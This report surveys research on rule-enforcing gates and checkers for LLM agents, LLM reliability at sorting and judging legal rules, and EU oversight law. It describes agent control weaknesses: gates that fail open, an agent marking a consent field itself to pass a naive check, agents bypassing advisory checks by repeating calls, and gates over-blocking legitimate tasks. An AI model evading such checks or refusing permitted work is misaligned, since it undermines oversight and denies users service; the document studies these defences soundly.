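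The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes the booking database. Some candidates applied this to eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed permission to look up a flight's status. RESOLVE limits confirmation rules to tools that change something.

Other checks look for conditions that depend on information the tool doesn't receive, or that no tool in the domain can satisfy. None of them needs a theorem prover or a second language model, because they only compare names in the rule with names in the tool descriptions and two small tables.

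Of 79 airline candidates, 10 became separate rules and 42 were duplicates that the compiler merged. Of 53 retail candidates, 5 became separate rules and 45 were merged as duplicates. RESOLVE found structural defects in 29 airline candidates and 7 retail ones, and repaired some of them. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

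These checks show that a rule can operate, but not that it matches the policy. In a telecom test, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. RESOLVE did not flag this rule. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

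The replay flags a rule only if it would have blocked at least 90 per cent of the successful calls to a tool, so it misses smaller errors. For example, the airline's policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. The basic economy rule also blocks these cabin changes, but it passed both the static checks and the replay. Two rules can also pass when checked separately but deadlock when used together, if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other.

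### What counts as a fact

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and what the user says, not from the agent's own claims. If the agent writes that the user has agreed to a cancellation, the gate still blocks the call until the user says so. This seems right, since the gate is there to check the agent.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a rival system whose verifier accepts the customer's messages as evidence of choices and consent, but accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results. For example, a customer's message can establish that she wants to cancel a flight, but not that her fare allows it.

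In NOMOS, each confirmation covers one attempted change. In one recorded conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's call because of a formatting error. The gate then blocked the agent's retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues defend this limit, arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved. But a gate could compare the two calls and allow the retry if only the formatting had changed.

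### Fewer violations, and what they cost

Yu and colleagues ran the benchmark with and without the gate, using Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, to avoid testing the compiled rules against themselves.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
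|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

A more capable agent would probably break the policy less often without a gate, which would leave less for the gate to prevent.

The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The handwritten rules require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rates fall to 36.8 and 13.6 per cent without the gate, and are 2.6 and 5.3 per cent with it. A language model's second opinion on a sample of 159 calls differed from the handwritten rules on 77 of them. The model got the facts wrong in 30 of these cases, but another 43 turned on what the confirmation clause requires, which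 a real airline could ask whoever wrote it.

The rise in completed airline tasks is weaker evidence than it looks that the gate does not block legitimate work. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks in which the correct response is to refuse a forbidden change. An agent that never changed anything might therefore complete nearly 48 per cent of the tasks, about the same as the agent with the gate. Yu and colleagues' second test, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, strengthens this concern. Completed tasks rose from 22.8 to 46.8 per cent, but the agent made only 28 calls that could change data in 250 conversations, compared with 413 without the gate.

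In the gate's favour, all 228 airline calls that it would have refused in the original recordings also broke the handwritten rules. But a call can break the rules simply because the agent forgot to ask for confirmation, and the customer's request may still be legitimate. The agent then has to ask and try again, and the pooled success rates don't show how often it managed this.

Retail is a better test because only 7 of the 114 tasks call for a refusal. The agent changed data there almost as often with the gate as without it, and the small drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

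The cost was much higher in some other domains. Yu and colleagues wrote one-page policies for the four sets of tasks in AgentDojo, another benchmark, and measured how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed:

| Tasks | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Most of the Slack rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. But a typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted, and the agent finds the link by reading the colleague's message. The gate blocks the agent from using that link because the user never named it.

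Many of these tasks might succeed if the gate could ask the user a question such as "May I open the link that Bob posted?" The benchmark could not have tested this, because its users give one instruction and never reply.

### Clauses that become no rule, or half a rule

NOMOS can answer only "allow" or "block". If a clause needs a condition that isn't on the list, RESOLVE rejects the candidate, so no rule is created and the tool runs without that check. Yu and colleagues call a clause that the compiler misses "silently unenforced".

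If the airline's policy let agents send compensation certificates "where reasonable", no program could evaluate that condition, and the only compiled rule on the certificate tool would be the one that requires the customer's confirmation. That rule would block few certificates, because most customers would confirm that they want compensation.

Some clauses lose the part that matters most for escalation when compiled. The airline policy says that if a passenger has already flown part of the journey, "the agent cannot help and transfer is needed". The compiled rule blocks the cancellation but doesn't require the transfer. The agent sees the policy sentence in the error message and may then transfer the customer, but the decision is left to the model. The confirmation rule is also incomplete, because it checks only for the "yes" and not whether the agent first listed the details of the change,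 as the policy requires.

Missing clauses can distort the measurements as well. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The handwritten rules originally lacked these clauses too. When Yu and colleagues added them, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent. A clause missing from both sets of rules would affect neither the gate nor the score.

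Even a complete set of rules about tool calls would miss steps that involve no guarded call. Kang and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the telecom requirements in the benchmark's policies depend on doing things in order, compared with under 5 per cent for the airline and the retailer. An agent that fixes a phone has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to do and check that it worked. Skipping the diagnosis changes nothing in the company's records.

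The system represents the policy as a graph of steps, and a language model checks the agent's progress after each message from the customer. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, the share of telecom tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 19 to 61 per cent. The system enforces the policy less strictly than a gate would, because an agent can ignore the advice and get an intercepted call through by immediately repeating it.

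NOMOS could deal with many missing clauses more simply. Its compilation reports already show that it produced candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Somebody could review the clauses without rules and name a person to decide each kind of case. The gate would then need a third verdict to hold the call while that person decides.

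### Gates that escalate and defer

In May 2026, two researchers at the bank Santander published an experiment in which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, decided 300 invented banking cases (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*). Each case had an amount, a risk score between 0 and 1, a score for how complete the file was, and up to five warning flags. The model could approve, approve conditionally, escalate, defer or decline.

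In one version the model reads the policy and applies it by itself. In the other, eight fixed gates take some decisions away from it:

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sanctions flag and risk above 0.9 | Decline |
| Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| At least two of the sanctions, money-laundering and insider flags, and risk above 0.6 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
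| At least three flags of any kind and risk above 0.85 | Escalate |
| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| File less than 15% complete | Defer |
| File less than 30% complete | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 |

All the gates but the last act before the model sees the case, and the last overrides the model's decision. Some gates can conflict. For example, a case with money-laundering and insider flags and a risk of 0.8 meets the conditions for both "decline" and "escalate", so somebody has to rank the gates.

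The second version also adds three controls on the model. It rejects explanations that are too short or repetitive, draws up the list of options before the model scores them, and fixes the random seed in advance.

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González were mainly interested in whether deferrals give reviewers useful information. Without the gates, 27.3 per cent of deferrals failed to name details of the case or to explain why those details prevented a decision. A typical example might read "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation". With the gates and other controls, the share fell to 7.4 per cent.

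This improvement comes from the gates' own deferrals, which get full marks automatically because their templates cite the exact threshold and what would resolve the case. About 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model still wrote were empty. Without the gates, the model deferred so few cases that the overall difference was not statistically significant under normal conditions. The finding is still useful for designers, because a program that checks thresholds can always report which one a case crossed, whereas a model may omit it.

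Accuracy rose from 42.2 to 90.9 per cent, but this is limited evidence about real banking. The correct answers came from another set of rules that used the same risk score as the gates, which favoured the gates. When the researchers removed information from the files, accuracy with the gates fell to 38.8 per cent, while the deferrals received their highest scores for content. The researchers conclude that a company should measure accuracy and the content of deferrals separately. That is good advice, although the content scores were high partly because the templates get full marks whether or not deferring was right.

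They also tried removing the "defer" option. The system then detected 50 per cent of the files they had deliberately stripped of information, instead of 55 per cent. The difference is about three cases in 60, and removing two of the other controls had almost as large an effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a separate "defer" verdict adds when "escalate" is available. Missing documents and questions of judgement should still go to different people. A program scored the explanations, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a human reviewer could have acted on them.

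### Asking the user

Other systems have access rules that can refer a decision to the user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information flows between them. When a flow matches a rule, the system blocks the call, allows it or asks the user, as the rule specifies.

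Asking the user works when the rule protects the user. Someone whose agent is about to email a private file can reasonably decide whether to allow it. But in customer service the user is the customer, and many rules protect the company. An airline would gain little from asking passengers whether they should get a refund. An "ask" verdict therefore needs to specify who should answer, as the router in a norm checker does.

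It also has to separate the cases that need a person from those that don't. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that vets a tool before any agent uses it and gives one of four verdicts: reject, admit with restrictions, admit with a warning, or admit. At its most accurate setting, the system's logic program gave "admit with restrictions" to all eight harmless tools in the test and to two of the eight malicious ones, so an administrator could learn little from that verdict about which tools to worry about. Once a tool is in use, the system only allows or blocks each call.

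### When no rule matches

NOMOS allows a call if no rule blocks it, so it fails open where the policy doesn't cover a case or the compiler missed something. In the banking experiment, the gates settled only 32.7 per cent of the normal cases, and the model decided the rest because no gate applied.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, denies requests by default. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. Yu and colleagues mention a system that translates agents' instructions into Cedar policies, so this default could also apply to AI agents.

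Cedar's treatment of errors partly undermines this caution. If a policy raises an error during evaluation, Cedar skips it and decides using the others. Suppose one policy permits the agent to issue refunds and another forbids refunds above $500. If a request omits the amount, the second policy raises an error because it depends on that value, so Cedar skips it and allows the refund under the first. An error in the first policy would have led to a denial instead.

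| | No rule matches | Missing fact in a rule that forbids | Missing fact in a rule that permits or sets a precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Allows the call | Allows the call unless another rule blocks it | Blocks the call |
| Cedar, if the missing fact causes an error | Denies the request | Skips the rule, so another policy may allow the request | Skips the rule, so it denies the request unless another policy permits it |
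| Banking experiment | The model decides | No separate treatment, but a very incomplete file leads to "defer" or "escalate" | The same |

Cedar and NOMOS have opposite defaults, but in both, a missing fact can stop a prohibition from applying. Yu and colleagues know this and prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Cedar has two safeguards, which work only if the developer uses them. It returns a list of errors with its decision, so an application can refuse or refer any request that produced an error. Its validator can also catch many policies with this problem before deployment, if the company has described what data each request should contain.

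### Products that trust the model to comply

Many deployed products have no gate for part of their policy. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found 14 policy layers, 5 of which rely on the model to obey written instructions. The survey doesn't show how many products rely on the model alone, because one product can have several layers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has both an instruction file that the model is supposed to follow and a list of blocked commands that a program enforces.

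How reliably a policy is enforced depends largely on who writes it. Users tend to write instructions in ordinary language, which the model interprets, while developers and administrators write configuration files or code that a program can enforce. Users therefore tend to get the weakest enforcement, and they are also the least able to check whether a rule works.

Asking for approval is more common. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 systems. A single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, and people who see that many may stop reading them. Users can often stop the requests by choosing "always allow", which turns one answer into a standing rule that few products let them narrow later.

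## Can language models tell which rules a program can check?

Before any of these gates can apply a rule, someone has to decide which parts of it a program can check. People wrote the list of conditions for NOMOS, and Garg and colleagues sorted the terms of the HIPAA clauses themselves. A company whose agent must obey thousands of regulators' rules may want a language model to do the sorting. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Anthony Rhodes of the company Confidential Core AI tests whether that is safe.

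Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If the sorter sends the deadline to a language-model judge, the firm pays for a model call it didn't need. Rhodes calls this under-claiming, and the firm can see it on its bill. If the sorter sends "material" to code, the program may pass every disclosure that mentions any conflict. Escalation doesn't catch this error, called over-claiming, because the system escalates only the conditions that the sorter has marked as needing judgement.

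### 832 conditions and four models

Rhodes collected 832 conditions, each a single requirement. Most came from four sets of policies:

| Source | Conditions | Share on which the models split |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 65% |
| Guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers | 56 | 52% |
| Rules for a working AI credit agent | 73 | 33% |
| Invented policies with known answers | 328 | 23% |

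The other 200 came from two benchmarks where the right label is fairly obvious. IFEval supplied 120 instructions that a program can verify, and MT-Bench supplied 80 open-ended tasks whose answers somebody has to judge for quality.

Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled every condition "decidable" or "judgement", with no option to answer "unsure". The instructions defined a condition as decidable if a fixed procedure over stated facts gives the exact answer without interpretation. Rhodes then repeated much of the exercise with different instructions and reworded conditions, bringing the total to about 22,000 labels.

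### Low agreement on regulatory text

Two models can agree often by chance, especially if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The published counts for GPT-4o and Llama on the 231 AI Act and FINRA conditions show how it works:

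| | Llama: decidable | Llama: judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o: decidable** | 39 | 2 |
| **GPT-4o: judgement** | 106 | 84 |

The two models gave the same label to 123 of the 231 conditions, or 53.2 per cent. GPT-4o labelled 41 conditions decidable and Llama labelled 145. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, they would have agreed 41.8 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.532 − 0.418) ÷ (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20.

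This was the lowest kappa for any pair on regulatory text, and the highest was 0.50. On the two benchmarks with obvious labels, kappa ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, so the models could do the task.

The table also shows that Llama gave the label "decidable" to nearly every condition that GPT-4o did. Given how often each model used each label, their kappa could not have exceeded 0.23. The models seem to rank conditions similarly by how easy they are to check, and to differ mainly in how strictly they apply the label. This is a less serious problem than random labelling, but a firm would still have to know which model was strict enough.

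How well language models can tell which rules a program can check depends on the material. The next table shows each model's over-claims as a share of the conditions that need judgement, and its under-claims as a share of the decidable ones. Llama's and Sonnet's under-claims and Opus's over-claims on regulatory text are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Over-claims, regulatory text | Under-claims, regulatory text | Over-claims, agent rules |
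|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes thinks the agent's rules mislead models because they mention database fields and so look mechanical.

These rates are less certain than the kappas, which need no reference labels. For the AI Act and FINRA conditions, the reference labels came from another language model, and the paper's main finding is that language models are unreliable at this task. For the agent's rules, Rhodes took the reference labels from the grading method recorded with each rule, and counted a rule as judgement if it needed both a program and a judge. Of the 24 judgement rules, 20 needed both. GPT-4o still over-claimed the most and Opus the least on the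 other four, but that is too small a sample to prove much.

Rhodes checked part of the result against labels from one person, who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, and GPT-4o was again the most cautious. But this time all four models leaned towards under-claiming, so the opposite biases did not recur. Rhodes attributes the difference to the use of whole rules, which a program can seldom settle completely.

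### Real ambiguity or unreliable models

The models may have disagreed because the conditions are borderline. Rhodes disputes this, arguing that the models gave confident, opposite labels and would have hedged if the conditions were ambiguous. This argument is weak because the instructions did not allow hedged answers.

A second test gives better evidence. A program added neutral wording around each condition without changing its meaning, and Rhodes checked whether each model kept its label. GPT-4o changed 44 per cent of its labels on disputed conditions and 7 per cent on clear ones, and Opus changed 33 and 5 per cent. Sonnet changed 13 and 10 per cent, and Llama changed more labels on the clear conditions than on the disputed ones. So at least two of the models do not apply a stable standard of their own. One would also expect some extra instability near any borderline.

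Vague instructions could be another cause of the disagreement. Rhodes wrote a longer version with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Rhodes had said in advance that a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of split conditions would support this explanation. The share fell by 31 points for the AI Act and 20 for FINRA, so vagueness explained much of the disagreement there, but it stayed at 33 per cent for the agent's rules.

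Accuracy rose much less than agreement. With the longer instructions, the models gave unanimous labels to 71 regulatory conditions they had disagreed on before, and 57.7 per cent of those labels matched the reference. A majority vote under the original instructions had matched the reference on 49.3 per cent of the same conditions, and labelling all 71 "decidable" would have matched it on 74.6 per cent. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions, and 75.9 per cent of those labels matched.

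Under the first set of examples, 29 of the 30 mismatches were under-claims, which waste model calls but don't let a violation through. A firm mainly worried about over-claiming could reasonably use the longer instructions for regulatory text, though the instructions would not help with its agent's own rules.

### Unanimity and the reference judge

Rhodes proposes a two-stage procedure, COVER ("corroborate-then-verify"). The first stage nominates the conditions that all four models call decidable. On regulatory text it nominated 33, of which 32 matched the reference label, but those 32 were only about a fifth of the decidable conditions. On the agent's rules it nominated 41, of which 7 needed judgement. By the published rates, Opus also over-claimed on seven of the agent's rules, so the other three models apparently caught none of its over-claims.

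The second stage has to test the nominations another way. Rhodes first had a model write the check that each condition implies, ran the check on sample cases, and admitted the condition if the check always agreed with a language model acting as a reference judge. This gate admitted 43 of 173 AI Act conditions, and 79.1 per cent of those 43 were decidable according to the reference labels.

That result came mostly from 16 conditions on which the judge gave the same verdict in every case. All 16 were decidable, but a check can match a constant verdict without testing anything. On the other 27, the gate was hardly better than picking at random. Of these, 66.7 per cent were decidable, compared with 62.2 per cent of all the conditions on which the judge's verdict varied.

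Agreement with a judge model shows that a program can imitate the model. If the model called every disclosure over 200 words "adequate", a word count would match it perfectly, but "adequate" would still be a judgement term. Requiring closer agreement would only select programs that imitate the model more closely.

### COVER's four tests

In the version of COVER that Rhodes settled on, no model's opinion decides whether a check is acceptable. A model first turns the condition into a set of named slots and a rule over them. At run time, a model fills the slots from the record of what the agent did, and ordinary code applies the rule. For the three-day deadline, the slots might be the date the firm recorded the conflict and the date it sent the disclosure. The check has to pass four tests:

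- **Structure.** The check must do more than return one slot. A single slot called "disclosure_was_timely" would hand the whole question back to the model that fills it.
- **Groundedness.** The slots must come from fields that the agent cannot write, such as the mail server's timestamp.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing a slot must be able to change the verdict. Moving the disclosure from the second day to the fifth should turn a pass into a failure.
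- **Invariance.** The verdict must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing its facts.

If a check fails a test, crashes or needs a missing field, COVER fails closed by sending the condition to a judge. The required share of grounded slots is configurable, and anything below 100 per cent would let a check rely partly on what the agent wrote about itself.

One of the credit agent's rules shows why groundedness matters. The agent must not set the field `customer_consent_logged` to "True" without the customer's explicit consent. A naive check would read the field and pass the case if the value is "True". If a customer says "I suppose so, let me think about it" and the agent sets the field to "True", this check would pass the violation, because the agent itself wrote the value being checked. COVER rejects this check even if all four models call the condition decidable.

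The firm could make part of the rule checkable by having a separate signature service record each consent. A program would then check for a signature dated before the agent changed the field, so the verdict would depend on the signature and not on how the conversation was worded. If the customer consented only aloud, a person would still have to decide whether "I suppose so" counts as explicit consent.

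### Twenty admitted conditions, three of them wrong

Rhodes ran the tests on the agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records of the agent's actions. At the strictest setting for invariance, COVER admitted 20 conditions, of which 17 (85 per cent) were decidable, compared with 67.1 per cent of all 73. A random selection of 20 would include at least 17 decidable conditions about one time in 25, and Rhodes compared more than one setting, which makes a chance result more likely.

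Unanimity alone did almost as well, at 82.9 per cent, and admitted twice as many conditions. The four tests rejected five of the seven judgement conditions that unanimity had admitted, but they also rejected most other conditions. Rhodes reports that COVER missed its target of beating unanimity's precision while saving a similar number of model calls.

Part of the trouble is that a model still fills the slots. One check was "not `agent_gave_restructuring_advice`", which leaves the model to decide what counts as advice. Rhodes tried to detect such slots by having the model fill each one five times, expecting its answers to vary where the slot required judgement. But the model made the same judgement each time, so the measure did no better than chance at separating conditions that required judgement from those that didn't.

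The tests also cannot show that a check covers the whole condition. One of the agent's obligations has three parts, and the check for it covered only one. A person comparing the obligation with its check could notice this quickly.

### How far the experiment reaches

The paper has a single author, who works at a company, and no one else appears to have replicated its results or published a reply yet. All the agent rules come from one credit agent. The four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the provider has since retired the version of Sonnet that Rhodes used.

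Rhodes later added a model trained to reason before answering. It was the most permissive of the five, over-claiming on 41 per cent of the regulatory judgement conditions and 92 per cent of the agent's. Rhodes concludes that the problem "does not dissolve with scale". This doesn't follow, because the added model has 14 billion parameters and Llama has 70 billion.

More capable models may well be better at telling which rules a program can check, but giving better answers does not guarantee it. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested a loosely related skill, picking a right answer from the model's own attempts, on 86 competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer in at least one of eight attempts on 54.7 per cent of the problems, but picked a right answer on only 41.9 per cent. Of the two models tested, the one that solved more problems had the larger gap between the two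 rates.

The paper's case for automating the sorting is weaker than its measurements. The paper treats the need for judgement as a property of the condition, not of the case, so each condition needs sorting only once per version of the rule. Yet Rhodes describes sorting as a decision that recurs at every action, too often for anyone to review. Rhodes estimates that thousands of restrictions may apply to one firm. At five minutes each, a lawyer could sort 5,000 conditions in about 420 hours. That is expensive, but a bank could afford it, and the models could help by flagging the conditions they classify differently.

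### The case for a model as the oracle

COVER sends the conditions it rejects to a language-model judge, not to a person. If such a judge were as good as an expert, a firm could easily avoid over-claiming by sending it every condition and writing no program checks. The firm would pay for more model calls but would no longer have to sort the conditions.

Some judges and scholars take seriously the idea of asking language models what words ordinarily mean. The American federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means in a case about whether an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), he reasoned that models learn from everything from novels to comment threads and can therefore predict how ordinary people use words. A judge with a dictionary and a few clerks has a much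 narrower sample of usage.

Models can also be more consistent than judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. It followed precedent closely and, unlike the judges, ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a case, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models made none, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

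### How well models agree with experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results for models judging compliance. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, many of them designed to breach the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply, and ten models did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median human rating on all but seven excerpts. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.863.

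The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.651 on a related measure, but this doesn't make the model better than an expert, because a median hides disagreement. The experts rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 5 would match the median perfectly even though one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply. Some models were also lenient. One of them, o3 mini, rated 54.2 per cent of the excerpts above the median and 1.7 per cent below it. A compliance checker with that bias would let violations through.

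Agreement can be even closer if experts first break the question down. For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) had experts write up to five criteria for a correct answer to each of 110 questions about the AI Act. GPT-5.4 then judged whether AI assistants' answers met them. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 decisions in a sample, but in two of these cases the model had given different verdicts on repeated runs, so the figure could have been 48.

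Here the model applied the experts' judgement rather than its own. One criterion required a clear "no" to a question about high-risk systems, and the model failed the answers in 45 of 48 decisions, often because an assistant's answer included "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues, whose company ran the study, concede that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

Results are weaker where the model has to weigh legal reasoning. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a judge model and legal experts assessed 50 appeal cases and agreed with a kappa of 0.452 on the one categorical measure. The paper calls this substantial, but agreement in that range is usually called "moderate". *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared three open-weight models with one expert on 30 human rights cases. Kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample was too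 small for a reliable estimate.

Purushothama and colleagues tested Newsom's idea with 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 lay people had already judged. At best, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61 per cent of the time. One dispute was over whether paint leaking from a sculptor's cracked bathtub counted as water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of the people did.

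The models' verdicts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Purushothama and colleagues asked each question in nine ways, some with awkward double negatives, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine for only 5 of the 138 disputes. A party to a real dispute could try different wordings until one gave the answer it wanted. GPT-4 and the other 14 models in the test are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

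### Whose judgement a model supplies

Steadier models could still disagree with each other where the law allows more than one interpretation. Lawyers have long debated, for example, whether a contract is a promise to be kept or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that this debate now extends to language models, and that choosing a model is itself an exercise of legal judgement. Rizner works for a legal software company, though his conclusion probably makes such software harder to sell.

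*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. For a judgement term, there may be no correct answer until someone with authority decides. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a model does not remove the judge's discretion, since inferring ordinary meaning still requires discretionary decisions. Posner's models scored perfectly on choice of law, but he still wants people to decide the close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

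Outside the courts, it is easier to give a model the authority to decide. An airline that wrote its own rule about "reasonable" compensation can let a model apply it, as long as the airline accepts the results and the rule does not restrict passengers' legal rights. Parties to a contract can agree to arbitration, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for it. A bank cannot give a model the authority to interpret a term in a statute. It can use a model to predict what the regulator would say, but it remains responsible if the prediction is wrong.

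Anyone who uses a model as an oracle also has to record which version answered. Rhodes reran the original test months later, and the three unchanged models reproduced between 97.2 and 99.4 per cent of their labels. The provider had upgraded the fourth model, and it did not reproduce its labels. Rhodes had also requested GPT-4o by a general name that doesn't specify a version, so nobody can now establish which version gave those labels.

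## European law on human oversight and the evidence on reviewers

An organisation that automates decisions about people in the European Union may have to provide a human reviewer, however good its checker is. This duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Both laws rest on the assumption that a person who oversees an automated decision can correct it. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested that assumption for decades, with mixed results.

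### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to use the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards.

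Under Article 22, a person usually intervenes after the decision, and only if someone asks. A checker that escalates cases brings a person in earlier and without a request, which the article does not require.

The word "solely" also leaves an obvious loophole, since an organisation could have a clerk approve every result. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

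### SCHUFA, where the score was the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. When OQ asked about her data, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

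The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), under whose *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, but it was less clear whether a score is a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges settled this by relying on the German court's account of what lenders do, which was that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

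The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. After the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provides one.

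The same reasoning could apply to a norm checker. Suppose a contractor's program tells a housing agency that an applicant is "ineligible", and staff reject nearly everyone with that verdict. The program's report may then count as the decision, even though an official signs the letter. The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", so an agency that relies on staff review to stay outside Article 22 should at least count how often staff depart from the verdict. A low count doesn't prove that staff are deferring to the program, because the program may be right. An "unknown" verdict with an open question is probably safer, since it gives the official no answer to copy.

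### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would have listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

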